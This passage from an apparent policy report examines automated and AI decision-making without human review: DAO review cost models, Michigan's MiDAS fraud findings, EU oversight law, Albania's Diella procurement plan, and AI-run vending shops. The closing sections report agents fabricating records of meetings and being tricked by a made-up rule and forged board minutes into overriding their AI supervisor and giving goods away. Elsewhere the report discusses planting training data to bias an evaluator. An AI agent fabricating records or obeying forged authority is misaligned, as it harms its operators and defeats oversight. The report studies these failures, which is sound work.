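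| Pay a grant of $10,000 | 2% | $10,000 | $50 | $160 | $549 |
| Change the rules that protect the whole treasury | 0.1% | $77 million | $1,000 | $61,600 | $1,499 |

On these assumptions, it is clearly better to make the interest-rate change quickly than to wait for review. Review would be worthwhile only if more than about 11% of such changes were wrong.

The price ceiling is different because updating it was never urgent. Nobody had updated the stored rate for over a year, and wstETH gains less than 0.1% in a week, so waiting another day would have made almost no difference. Review is worthwhile for a program's first update, which is the one that went wrong at Aave. Once the program has a long record, the effort of checking every update outweighs the benefit. An AI agent would have to build that record again whenever its operator installed a new model, given how differently successive models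 judged PowerDAO's proposals.

Small grants can also go out without review because a reviewer's time costs more than the likely loss. That comparison treats each grant as a separate risk, but an applicant who finds a wording that fools the agent could use it in a hundred applications and collect $1 million. If there is a 2% chance of this, and checking ten of the hundred applications would expose the trick 80% of the time, the checks would cost about $5,500 and prevent an expected loss of $16,000.

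Waiting is much better for changes to the rules that protect the treasury. It breaks even if about one such change in 41,000 is malicious. The true advantage is probably larger, because the chance of an attack depends on the rules. Beanstalk's attacker came because the emergency rule made the attack possible. An average also understates the harm of a loss that a DAO cannot survive.

These results depend heavily on q. If nobody reads the queued decisions, q is zero and the wait only costs money, unless the delay itself defeats the attack, as it would have at Beanstalk. Decisions could realistically go unread in organisations where few members even vote. Beanstalk's founders read the proposals and still missed the danger, so a DAO that relies on a waiting period needs to pay someone competent to review decisions during it.

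An automatic check can improve the trade-off between speed and safety, since a simulation takes seconds and costs little. It would help catch errors like Aave's, where the right answer is easy to state in advance, but it is less useful for judging whether a grant deserves the money.

Another way to make fast decisions safer is to limit the loss they can cause. Aave tried to do this by limiting the size of each change, but a change of under 3% was enough to put $26 million of collateral up for sale. A rule that pauses liquidations after a sudden fall in the ceiling would limit the loss more directly. Members suggested this, and Chaos Labs replied that it could interfere with the ceiling's purpose. When someone is inflating the price of wstETH, the ceiling has to be below the reported price, and a program would need some way to distinguish that case from a ceiling set too low by mistake.

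## Michigan's unemployment system: fraud findings with no human review

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) searched the records of people who had claimed unemployment benefits from the state, found tens of thousands of them guilty of fraud and collected the penalties, often before anyone had looked at the case. Unlike people who put their money into Beanstalk or Aave, these claimants had no choice about being subject to the system. Its record tests two arguments for dropping human review, consistency and scale.

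MiDAS was not an AI agent. In its *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", chains of if-then rules that the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had supplied. It applied a law to one person at a time and did not make collective decisions. But the agency had made a general choice about how to treat everybody, which the software carried out thousands of times. A DAO that wrote funding criteria once and let agents judge every application would be doing much the same. Unlike MiDAS, a language model could read a claimant's explanation, so the lessons that apply best to AI agents are about rules, notices and appeals.

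### From a data mismatch to a seized tax refund

Michigan had financial reasons to look for fraud. According to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024), the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state auditor found that it had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. Staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the penalty too harsh, and their hesitation had worked as an informal human check. A consulting firm, CSG, advised the agency to change that culture.

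A later opinion in the same lawsuit, *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), sets out how a case proceeded:

1. MiDAS compared a person's benefits with the wages their employer had reported for that quarter, and flagged any conflict.
2. It sent the person a questionnaire, by post or through an online account. People with online accounts had 10 days to reply and the others had 14.
3. If no reply came, MiDAS recorded that the person had intentionally deceived the agency. Certain answers led to the same finding.
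4. It demanded the overpaid benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount and interest of 1% a month.
5. If the person did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, the state took their tax refunds and then part of their wages.

The first step could create a conflict where none existed. If an employer did not break wages down by week, MiDAS divided the quarterly total by 13. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other nine weeks. MiDAS would have assigned them $400 in wages for every week, making it seem that they had hidden earnings while claiming benefits. One claimant's notice listed $733.45 for each of 13 weeks. Even accurate records could conflict. Northern Express describes a woman who was paid every two weeks and reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she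 earned in each week, so the figures differed, and it took her a year and a half to clear her name.

The third step contained the worst mistake. Michigan law defines fraud as an intentional falsehood, but MiDAS could not judge intent, so it treated a failure to reply as proof. People had many innocent reasons for not replying. The system searched up to six years back, so it contacted people who had stopped claiming benefits long before and no longer checked their accounts. Its emails did not mention fraud, and it kept sending letters to addresses after earlier ones had been returned undelivered. Those who did reply could still incriminate themselves by ticking "I needed the money", even if they had just denied giving false information.

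The system was consistent, because everyone who failed to reply got the same finding. It also achieved the scale its designers wanted. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency made more than 26,000 fraud findings in 2014, over five times the yearly average. Consistency made things worse, because the careless rule wronged nearly all of the people accused, more than a careless examiner would have.

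### What the agency found when it checked

The state later had to re-examine its own findings. The first review covered 22,427 fully automated cases and overturned 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to the Associated Press (2017). That is the best-known figure about MiDAS, but it comes from an early stage. The complete results appeared in August 2017 in the agency's statement *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

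| How the agency had reached its finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer program, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency reversed about 44,100 findings, or 70%. Most of the people whose findings were reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not meant to cheat. They might still owe the overpayment, but not a penalty of up to four times that amount.

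The table leaves out 4,955 cases that had already gone through an appeal, about 7% of the total. The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan’s jobless benefits program* reports that, according to the state auditor, only 8% of computer-determined fraud findings were upheld on appeal. Few people appealed, although most had a good case. Many learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal had passed.

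Even a timely appeal did not always protect people. Grant Bauserman received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested promptly. The agency still took his tax refund in June 2015, then declared its findings "null and void" that September, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). An organisation that replaces human review with appeals should expect most of its errors to stand, unless it makes sure people hear about each decision and suspends it while they contest it.

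### Why 85% against 44% is not a fair comparison

Nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, so the comparison doesn't show that involving a person halved the error rate. In *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the agency described the second group as cases with staff involvement "and contact with the claimant". People who never replied would therefore mostly have been in the first group, and the District Court reports that the review overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply.

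This difference alone could account for the whole gap. Suppose the reviewers reversed all the no-reply findings and 30% of the others, whether or not a person had been involved in making them. If no-reply findings made up 79% of the automated findings and 20% of those with human involvement, the reversal rates would be 85% and 44%, even if human involvement had no benefit. The true shares are unknown, though a federal report quoted by the court found that most of the automated fraud findings it examined rested on an unreturned questionnaire.

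Human involvement was also limited, because staff who decided cases used the same logic trees as the computer. According to the agency's statement *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), by May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of the staff-assisted findings it had checked. Averaged quarterly wages, an estimate that investigators had failed to correct, caused 72% of those reversals.

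Even the division into two groups is doubtful. The agency told the court that only about 14.8% of its findings might have been fully automated, but its own 2017 table implies 64%. In one claimant's case, an agency witness said an examiner had made the decision. But the log showed the word "batch", which indicates an automatic step, and the case had moved through its last stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

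Even allowing for these objections, the error rates weaken both sides' arguments. Most fully automated fraud findings were wrong, and so were 44% of those in which a person had some part.

### Nine years to a settlement

It was hard to establish who was responsible, as opponents of unreviewed decisions would predict. FAST Enterprises had written the software, but agency witnesses testified that the agency alone controlled the logic trees. CSG had managed the project, but its chief executive said it had no power to set the rules. According to the same District Court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the agency's director had the final say over forms and changes but said she knew of no real problems. The opinion also records that the lawyer in charge of policy testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and been ignored, and that the head of collections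 had no power to stop a collection.

Claimants brought three main lawsuits over the fraud findings. The first, filed in federal court in April 2015, ended in early 2017 with an agreement that required the agency to review its automated findings. The agency had already switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned the director that the system was finding fraud too often. A 2016 state law prohibited findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

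Bauserman sued the state for damages. The state argued that claimants already had other remedies, but in July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that they could sue. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that about 3,200 people shared the money, an average of roughly $6,250 each before legal fees. Only people who had been forced to pay, or had lost tax refunds, without a chance to defend themselves were eligible, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). Separately, the agency had set out in 2017 to refund more than $20.8 million.

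The third lawsuit, Cahoo's, was against individual officials and contractors. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled that the last two officials in the case were immune because no earlier judgment had clearly established that procedures like these were unlawful. It did not decide whether the procedures were lawful. The claimants settled with the contractors in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*).

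The state paid, the contractors settled, and no official was held personally liable in Cahoo's case. The agency's director had moved to "special projects" in 2017. The opponents were only partly right, because somebody did eventually explain the errors, correct them and compensate people. But that took almost nine years and depended on a defendant that could not disappear and had money to pay. A DAO might be able to disappear and might have no money, and Delaware's proposal for companies managed by an AI agent again raises the question of who is liable.

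### Would a human reviewer have helped?

Supporters of unreviewed decisions can make a strong argument that restoring human review in cases like this may achieve little, because reviewers tend to approve whatever the machine recommends.

Much of the evidence for this appears in Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, others insist that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest demand "meaningful" oversight. His argument runs as follows:

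- These policies make sense only if people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
- Most research suggests that they cannot do so reliably.
- The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe enough to use, and shift the blame for errors onto junior staff who have little control over the system.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Green cites studies of automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check less carefully. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. People also make mistakes when they disagree with a machine. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were harsher toward Black defendants than toward white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations did not reliably help, and sometimes made people trust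 wrong advice more. Training and explicit instructions to verify the output did not remove the bias either.

More recent reviews suggest the same. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial gap in them. It also cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. According to *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), a system can change what people pay attention to and how confident they feel even when they keep formal authority to decide.

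*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on simulated parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendation. This measure needs care because agreeing with good advice is the right response. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it in 95% of cases, while a reviewer who approves everything without reading it agrees in 100%. Researchers can tell the two apart only by looking at the cases where the AI was wrong. A reviewer who stops almost none of those errors can still appear highly accurate overall.

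Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that it suits the task and that the proposed human oversight works, and to obtain public approval. He argues that if an algorithm is too unreliable to use without a reviewer, adding one rarely makes it reliable enough, but he does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. His argument counts against opponents who treat a human signature as a fix, and also against supporters who cite the weakness of reviewers as evidence that the algorithm is good.

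### Signing and investigating

Green notes an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff who used a risk-scoring tool overrode many of its errors. Such staff can consider the report about the family as well as the score. This suggests a distinction, often missed in the debate about "a human in the loop", between a reviewer who can only sign off on a decision and one who can investigate it.

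A reviewer who only signs off on a decision sees the recommendation and the data behind it. A Michigan examiner who was shown a wage of $400 a week and an unreturned questionnaire, and who followed the logic tree, would have reached the same fraud finding as the computer. An investigator could have phoned the employer for the weekly figures, noticed that the letter had come back undelivered, or asked the claimant what had happened. Michigan moved to this kind of investigation after August 2015. An agency spokesman said in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) that trained staff now investigated every suspected fraud and contacted the claimant or employer when they needed more information.

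Reviewers need to be able to disagree with a system in practice as well as on paper. CSG had recommended that examiners review MiDAS's proposed decisions. Under its plan, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the system but not to agree with it, so examiners in an office with a large backlog would soon have learned that agreeing was easier.

Reviewers also need to see the right cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, observes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach a reviewer. In Michigan, cases with unanswered questionnaires had the weakest evidence of fraud but were the most likely to go straight to a finding. A DAO that sent people only the proposals its agent marked as uncertain would take a similar risk, because no one would review the agent's confident mistakes.

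Having people investigate each case would have been expensive but easily worth it. The 67,700 cases over 22 months averaged nearly 3,100 a month. If each took two hours, they would have occupied about 40 full-time investigators, and at an assumed $50 an hour, each case would have cost $100 to investigate. If 70% of the findings were wrong, each wrong finding cost the claimant $5,000, and investigators caught only one error in ten, they would still have prevented an average of $350 of harm per case. Delay would have done little harm, since many of the cases concerned benefits paid years before.

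The agency had little reason to make this calculation, because it would have paid for the investigators while claimants bore the losses. A fund of penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. Applicants to a DAO are in a similar position, because if an agent wrongly turns them down, they lose the grant and the members keep the money.

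A single change to the MiDAS code, to stop treating a failure to respond as fraud, would have prevented a large share of the errors without an investigator. But people had to recognize that the rule was wrong, and some did, including the agency's own policy lawyer. Reviewers who read a sample of finished cases each month and had the authority to suspend a rule might have achieved more than reviewers who signed every case.

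### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law with suitable safeguards permits, or to which the person has explicitly agreed. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still request human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The article applies regardless of the type of software, so it would cover logic trees like Michigan's.

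Green objects that the word "solely" invites rubber-stamping, because an organisation can add a person who approves everything and claim that the article no longer applies. The right to ask for a human afterwards also puts the burden on people who may not know they have that right, as happened with appeals in Michigan.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the first loophole on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone credit after receiving a low score. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even though the lender makes the final decision. The same reasoning could extend to a committee that almost always follows an AI agent's recommendation.

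The EU's AI Act adds a duty closer to Green's concerns. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop the system. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

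Both laws were written mainly with decisions about individuals in mind, and they leave out much of what organisations decide collectively:

| Decision made with no human review | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act oversight duty |
|---|---|---|
| A state finds a benefit claimant guilty of fraud and reclaims the money | Applies | Applies if the software counts as AI, which hand-written rules generally do not |
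| A DAO refuses a developer a grant | May apply if the refusal seriously affects that person | Not on the high-risk list |
| A public body chooses between companies' bids | Generally does not apply, because companies are not protected | Not on the high-risk list |
| A DAO changes its fees, its lending limits or its voting rules | Does not apply, because the decision is not about a particular person | Not on the high-risk list |

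The last row covers some of the most consequential decisions. A change to the voting rules can affect every member of a DAO more than any single grant does, yet neither provision entitles members to human review of it. Even where the oversight duty applies, it may suit AI agents poorly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the usual models of human oversight assume a program hands its output to a person, but an agent that votes and triggers the payment itself skips that step. Most collective decisions therefore need human review only if an organisation's own rules or some other law require it.

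## Albania's AI minister for public tenders

Neither of these EU laws generally requires a person to check how a public body chooses between companies' bids. In September 2025 the government of Albania, a candidate for EU membership, promised to gradually hand that choice to an AI system called Diella. The government's main argument was that a program cannot take bribes, as officials do. By November 2026 it was saying instead that people would keep making the decisions.

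### From chatbot to "minister"

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. According to Anliker, a journalist for a Swiss newspaper, Microsoft developed it with AKSHI, the state's information technology agency, which reports directly to Prime Minister Edi Rama. Official figures reported by Brussels Signal (2025) show that the assistant helped issue 36,600 digital documents and provided nearly 1,000 services in its first months. This was clerical work and did not involve judging bids.

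On 11 September 2025 Rama presented Diella as a member of the new cabinet. According to Brussels Signal, he promised tenders "100 per cent free of corruption" and said that the ministries would gradually lose the power to choose the winners. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault (2025) connects the plan with Albania's hope of joining the EU by 2030, since the EU has repeatedly named corruption as a key issue. International IDEA's *Albania* (2025) reports that prosecutors indicted the deputy prime minister in October 2025 for allegedly manipulating the procurement of a €190 million tunnel.

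Diella never legally became a minister. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the official list of ministers that the president approved on 15 September did not include it. DW, Tirana Times (2025) and Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* all report that a decree instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". DW places this in Article 2 and Tirana Times in Article 3. Kayser-Bril dates the decree to 19 September.

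The constitutional objection is that Article 100 requires every member of the government to be a natural person who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. Fortune (2025) reports that on 18 September the government played a video in parliament in which the avatar replied that the constitution speaks of institutions that serve the people, not of flesh. That reply does not address whether the avatar can deliberate, vote or bear responsibility. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister is accountable to citizens, which an algorithm cannot be.

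The decree does at least make Rama politically responsible for the system, but that doesn't establish whom a company can sue if it wrongly loses a tender. Hazizaj said that existing laws did not settle who was legally accountable for what an AI does. The avatar has already led to a lawsuit by the actor Anila Bisha, who says the government used her face and voice without permission. The government denies this. According to DW, her €1 million claim names the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, Rama and a private company that helped produce the avatar.

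### What Diella has decided so far

Diella does not appear to have decided any tenders. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role, and an IT specialist, Besmir Semanaj, called it "just a chatbot". IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. In an undated notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, the government's Media and Information Agency gives the economy minister's target for bringing AI into procurement as autumn of the following year.

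On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new purchasing model, in which a Central Purchasing Operator will plan and carry out purchases for the ministries with help from the United Nations' procurement agency. In the speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said Albania was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. So 14 months after the promise, the system that would let Diella evaluate bids did not yet exist.

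Under the plan, Diella will collect information about each company from more than 40 public registers, so bidders no longer have to gather the documents themselves. It will also supervise the technical specifications, the price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. The agency's introduction to the speech says that technology will support every step but humans will still make the decisions. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* quotes Rama making the same commitment.

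A week earlier, in Paris, Rama had described the goal as public procurement done entirely with AI (Aleksi 2026, *“IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi*). The two statements are compatible if AI has a part in every step and people still choose the winner. But then AI would only be advising, whereas the promise of September 2025 sounded as if AI would make the final decision. Half of the promise survives, because the central operator takes work away from the ministries, but that work goes to another office staffed by people.

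Rama also announced a second AI assistant, "Gjoni", which will appear soon and handle some procurement processes, though he did not specify which. He hopes that once Diella and Gjoni have much more control of the process, losing bidders will believe that they lost on merit. Until then, bidders will be able to check every page by hand. In *Pas “Diellës”, krijohet “Gjoni”* (2026), Rama acknowledges that this differs from the original idea and says there will be no closed process "on Diella's screen". The change addresses a concern, reported a year earlier in Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister*, that people could not challenge a machine presented as perfect.

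However, keeping people in charge weakens the original anti-corruption argument for the AI minister. A program cannot take a bribe, but if an official has the final say, a company can still bribe the official.

### The investigation into AKSHI

In December 2025 Albania's special prosecutors against corruption and organised crime placed AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. Tirana Times reports measures against eight people in all. The prosecutors were examining 12 AKSHI tenders that they suspected had been decided in advance, most of them for maintaining government servers, according to Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest*.

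According to a later investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, summarised by IntelliNews, prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

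These are allegations. Prosecutors had charged the two officials and two company owners, and the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but by August 2026 nobody had been indicted and no court had ruled on guilt. The suspect tenders did not include the development of Diella, and there is no evidence that anyone tampered with the system. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement, which the known facts don't establish. Dr. Hoxhaj, an expert quoted in Alfapress' version of a *New York Times* article, takes a more favourable view and points out that the government has not interfered in the investigation.

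Even if every defendant turns out to be innocent, the case shows that an AI evaluator would depend on people at an agency like AKSHI to run the servers, hire the contractors and install the updates.

### Where people still shape a tender

Having a program judge the bids does not guarantee a clean tender, because judging is only one stage and people control the others. The argument that automation removes corruption rests on two premises: corruption needs someone who gains by favouring a bidder, and a program has nothing to gain. These premises support the conclusion only for the stage the program controls.

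The first opportunity to rig a tender comes with the specification, the document that describes what the state wants to buy. An official can copy a favoured company's product sheet into it, or demand experience that only one local firm has. Rivals then fail to qualify, and even an honest evaluator, human or AI, has to reject them.

A subtler method is to use the criteria. Suppose two companies bid to build a data centre. The cheaper bid gets 100 points for price, the other gets proportionally fewer, and experts award points for quality.

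| | Price | Price points | Quality points | Total if price counts for 60% | Total if price counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | €8 million | 100 | 70 | 88 | 82 |
| Company B | €10 million | 80 | 90 | 84 | 86 |

Company A wins whenever price counts for more than half of the total. An official who knows the market can guess how the two bids will compare and set the weight for price at 40% before they arrive. The state then pays €2 million more, even if the evaluator scores both bids perfectly. This kind of favouritism is hard to prove because quality is sometimes worth the extra money. Whoever sets the weights in QOC DAO has the same power.

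The data can also be wrong. If Diella takes its information from 40 registers, a clerk could change who qualifies by deleting a favoured company's tax debt or leaving a false one on a rival's record. Kayser-Bril warns that someone could alter the code or plant misleading examples in the training data to favour certain bidders "without leaving a trace". The government could make that harder by publishing a fingerprint of every version of the system and its inputs, as Cybergov does. This would expose later changes, but not a bias present from the start.

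The state also has to buy, host and maintain the system that evaluates bids, and it cannot use that system to award the first contract for it. The winner might gain access to the scores of every later tender. A company that controls the software could influence thousands of decisions, rather than the one it could corrupt by bribing a member of an evaluation committee. Tirana Times reports that AKSHI's contractors have had strikingly high profits compared with their revenue. These profits suggest how valuable the contracts are, though they don't prove wrongdoing.

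The override lets an official reject the system's recommendation. The official might also cancel a tender after seeing the scores and start again, or rerun the evaluation until the preferred company comes first, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the state publishes only the final score, outsiders will not know about the earlier runs.

Some corruption happens outside bid evaluation. If the allegation about the kidnapped entrepreneur is true, criminals used violence to stop appeals, and no scoring system would have prevented it. Transparency International's *5D case* describes another Albanian prosecution, in which the heads of public institutions allegedly appointed the bid evaluators and then signed the contracts themselves. An AI evaluator outside their control might have helped with that, but some of the money allegedly left the contractor through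 fictitious invoices after the evaluators had finished.

### What automation could improve

Supporters can accept all of this and still argue that Diella would make corruption harder. A committee may interpret "relevant experience" generously for a friend's company and strictly for its competitor. Software that applies one interpretation to every bid prevents this. But a bad rule does more harm when a system applies it consistently, as Michigan's fraud findings showed.

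A second advantage is that an electronic system can keep a record of every document, score and change as it happens. A losing bidder who can read that record has a much stronger basis for an appeal, and prosecutors have evidence that doesn't depend on a witness. The record also makes it riskier for a corrupt official to override the system, because the official would have to write down a reason for rejecting the recommended bid.

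Companies would also have fewer private dealings with officials. At present they have to collect papers from several offices, and an official can ask for a favour at each visit. Drawing the information directly from the registers would remove many of those visits. It would also stop officials from using a missing certificate as an excuse to exclude an unwelcome bidder.

These are good reasons to automate much of procurement, but none of them requires AI to make the final decision, and ordinary software could keep the records and connect the registers. The reasons therefore support the plan of November 2026 better than the promise of September 2025. AI might help most earlier, when officials draft the specifications. Rama's plan includes AI for risk analysis, and a language model could compare each draft with thousands of earlier specifications and flag any draft that only one known supplier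 could meet. An investigator could then question the official before any company bids.

### How to tell whether it works

Figures in Rama's speech could serve as a starting point. Negotiated contracts with no public notice fell from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the most recent full year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the EU. Small and medium-sized companies won 93% of contracts in Albania and 46% in the EU, though Rama conceded that the EU's economy has a different structure.

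If the figures are right, Albania achieved a great deal before AI evaluated any bids. They also say little about the value of the contracts, since a €10,000 order for office chairs and a €190 million tunnel each count once. Nor does a second bid prove competition, because a company can ask a friendly firm to submit a worse one. To judge Diella's effect, outsiders would need the following for every tender:

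- the specification, estimated cost and weights, including all earlier drafts and who changed them;
- every bidder, its owners, and the reason for any exclusion or withdrawal;
- the AI's scores from every run, the version of the software, and the official's reason for any override;
- complaints and their outcomes;
- the final amount paid, along with any changes to the contract after signature.

To measure the effect of AI support, the government could randomly choose which tenders receive it during the first year. A before-and-after comparison could not separate that effect from the effect of central purchasing, which the government is introducing at the same time. If AI support reduced the share of contracts with a single bid from 23% to 18%, researchers would need about 1,000 tenders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The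 trial would reveal little about the largest contracts, which are too few for statistical analysis and would need individual audits.

Before the new system is ready, the government could test Diella on old tenders, including some that courts have found to be rigged. Diella should receive the draft specifications as well as the bids. If an official had written the specification to suit one company, a system given only the bids would probably choose that company again.

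## Project Vend and Andon Market: shops run by AI

Diella has not yet chosen a winning bid, so it offers no evidence on how an AI agent behaves once it controls money. A few small shops run by AI agents do offer some. Since early 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, have let agents choose stock, set prices and deal with customers. A shop manager doesn't decide on behalf of members, but these agents met two difficulties that an AI decision-maker in a DAO would also meet. People tried to persuade the agents to give them what they wanted, and instructions came from people who may not have had the authority to give them.

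### The first month

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that an AI agent ran for about a month in spring 2025 in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and started with some money and the goal of making a profit. It decided what to sell, what to charge and when to reorder. It could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and change the prices at the checkout. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

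Claudius lost money. It found suppliers quickly and refused requests for dangerous goods, but it passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It lost the most on tungsten cubes, which an employee had requested as a joke, because it sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

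At one point Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and promised to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer. Its notes later recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened. An audit of an agent's decisions should therefore not rely on the agent's own notes.

Other models did little better. By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of several companies, running on six models. Its *Safety Report August 2025* puts total sales at just over $14,000 and says that no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened. During a "Happy Hour" promotion, one agent sold store credits worth $50 for $1 each. In a single conversation, one customer bought $50,000 of credit for $1,000, creating a loss of 3.5 times the total sales of all seven machines. The same promotion offered a Tesla Cybertruck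 for $1. The agent asked Andon Labs for guidance only after somebody questioned whether it could afford the promotion, and it then cancelled orders.

### An AI manager for the AI shopkeeper

In a second phase, the shop did much better and loss-making weeks largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). Anthropic had moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and opened more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. It also gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and an inventory list that showed what each item had cost.

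According to Anthropic, one of the changes that helped most was a simple procedure that required Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before answering a request. Previously, it had just named a low price. Under the new instructions, its quotes were higher and its delivery dates later, but both were realistic.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, joined as "CEO" to set targets and approve financial decisions. This amounted to a small test of replacing human review with AI review, and the AI reviewer was lenient. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which bring in no revenue. It approved roughly 89% of Claudius's requests to treat customers generously and turned down more than a hundred. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of Seymour. Both agents ran on the same model and shared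 many blind spots, as one would expect from Kohli's finding that AI models' errors are highly correlated.

People caught some mistakes that both agents had missed. The agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, which is below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. It also couldn't pay for stock by itself, because Anthropic wanted a person to check every purchase.

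### The forged board papers

In November 2025 Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to trick Claudius, an AI agent running a vending machine in their newsroom. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, describes the test in an article republished by To Vima. The first version of Claudius ran on the older Sonnet 3.7 model. One journalist made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told Claudius it was breaking the rule and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation, a live fish and several bottles of wine and gave them away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt.

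After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash. For a while, both agents refused all special requests. Then a reporter presented a document describing the business as a public-benefit company whose purposes included fun for the newsroom, along with minutes of a board meeting that had never taken place. In the minutes, the board suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour, which accepted this after some discussion, and everything was free again.

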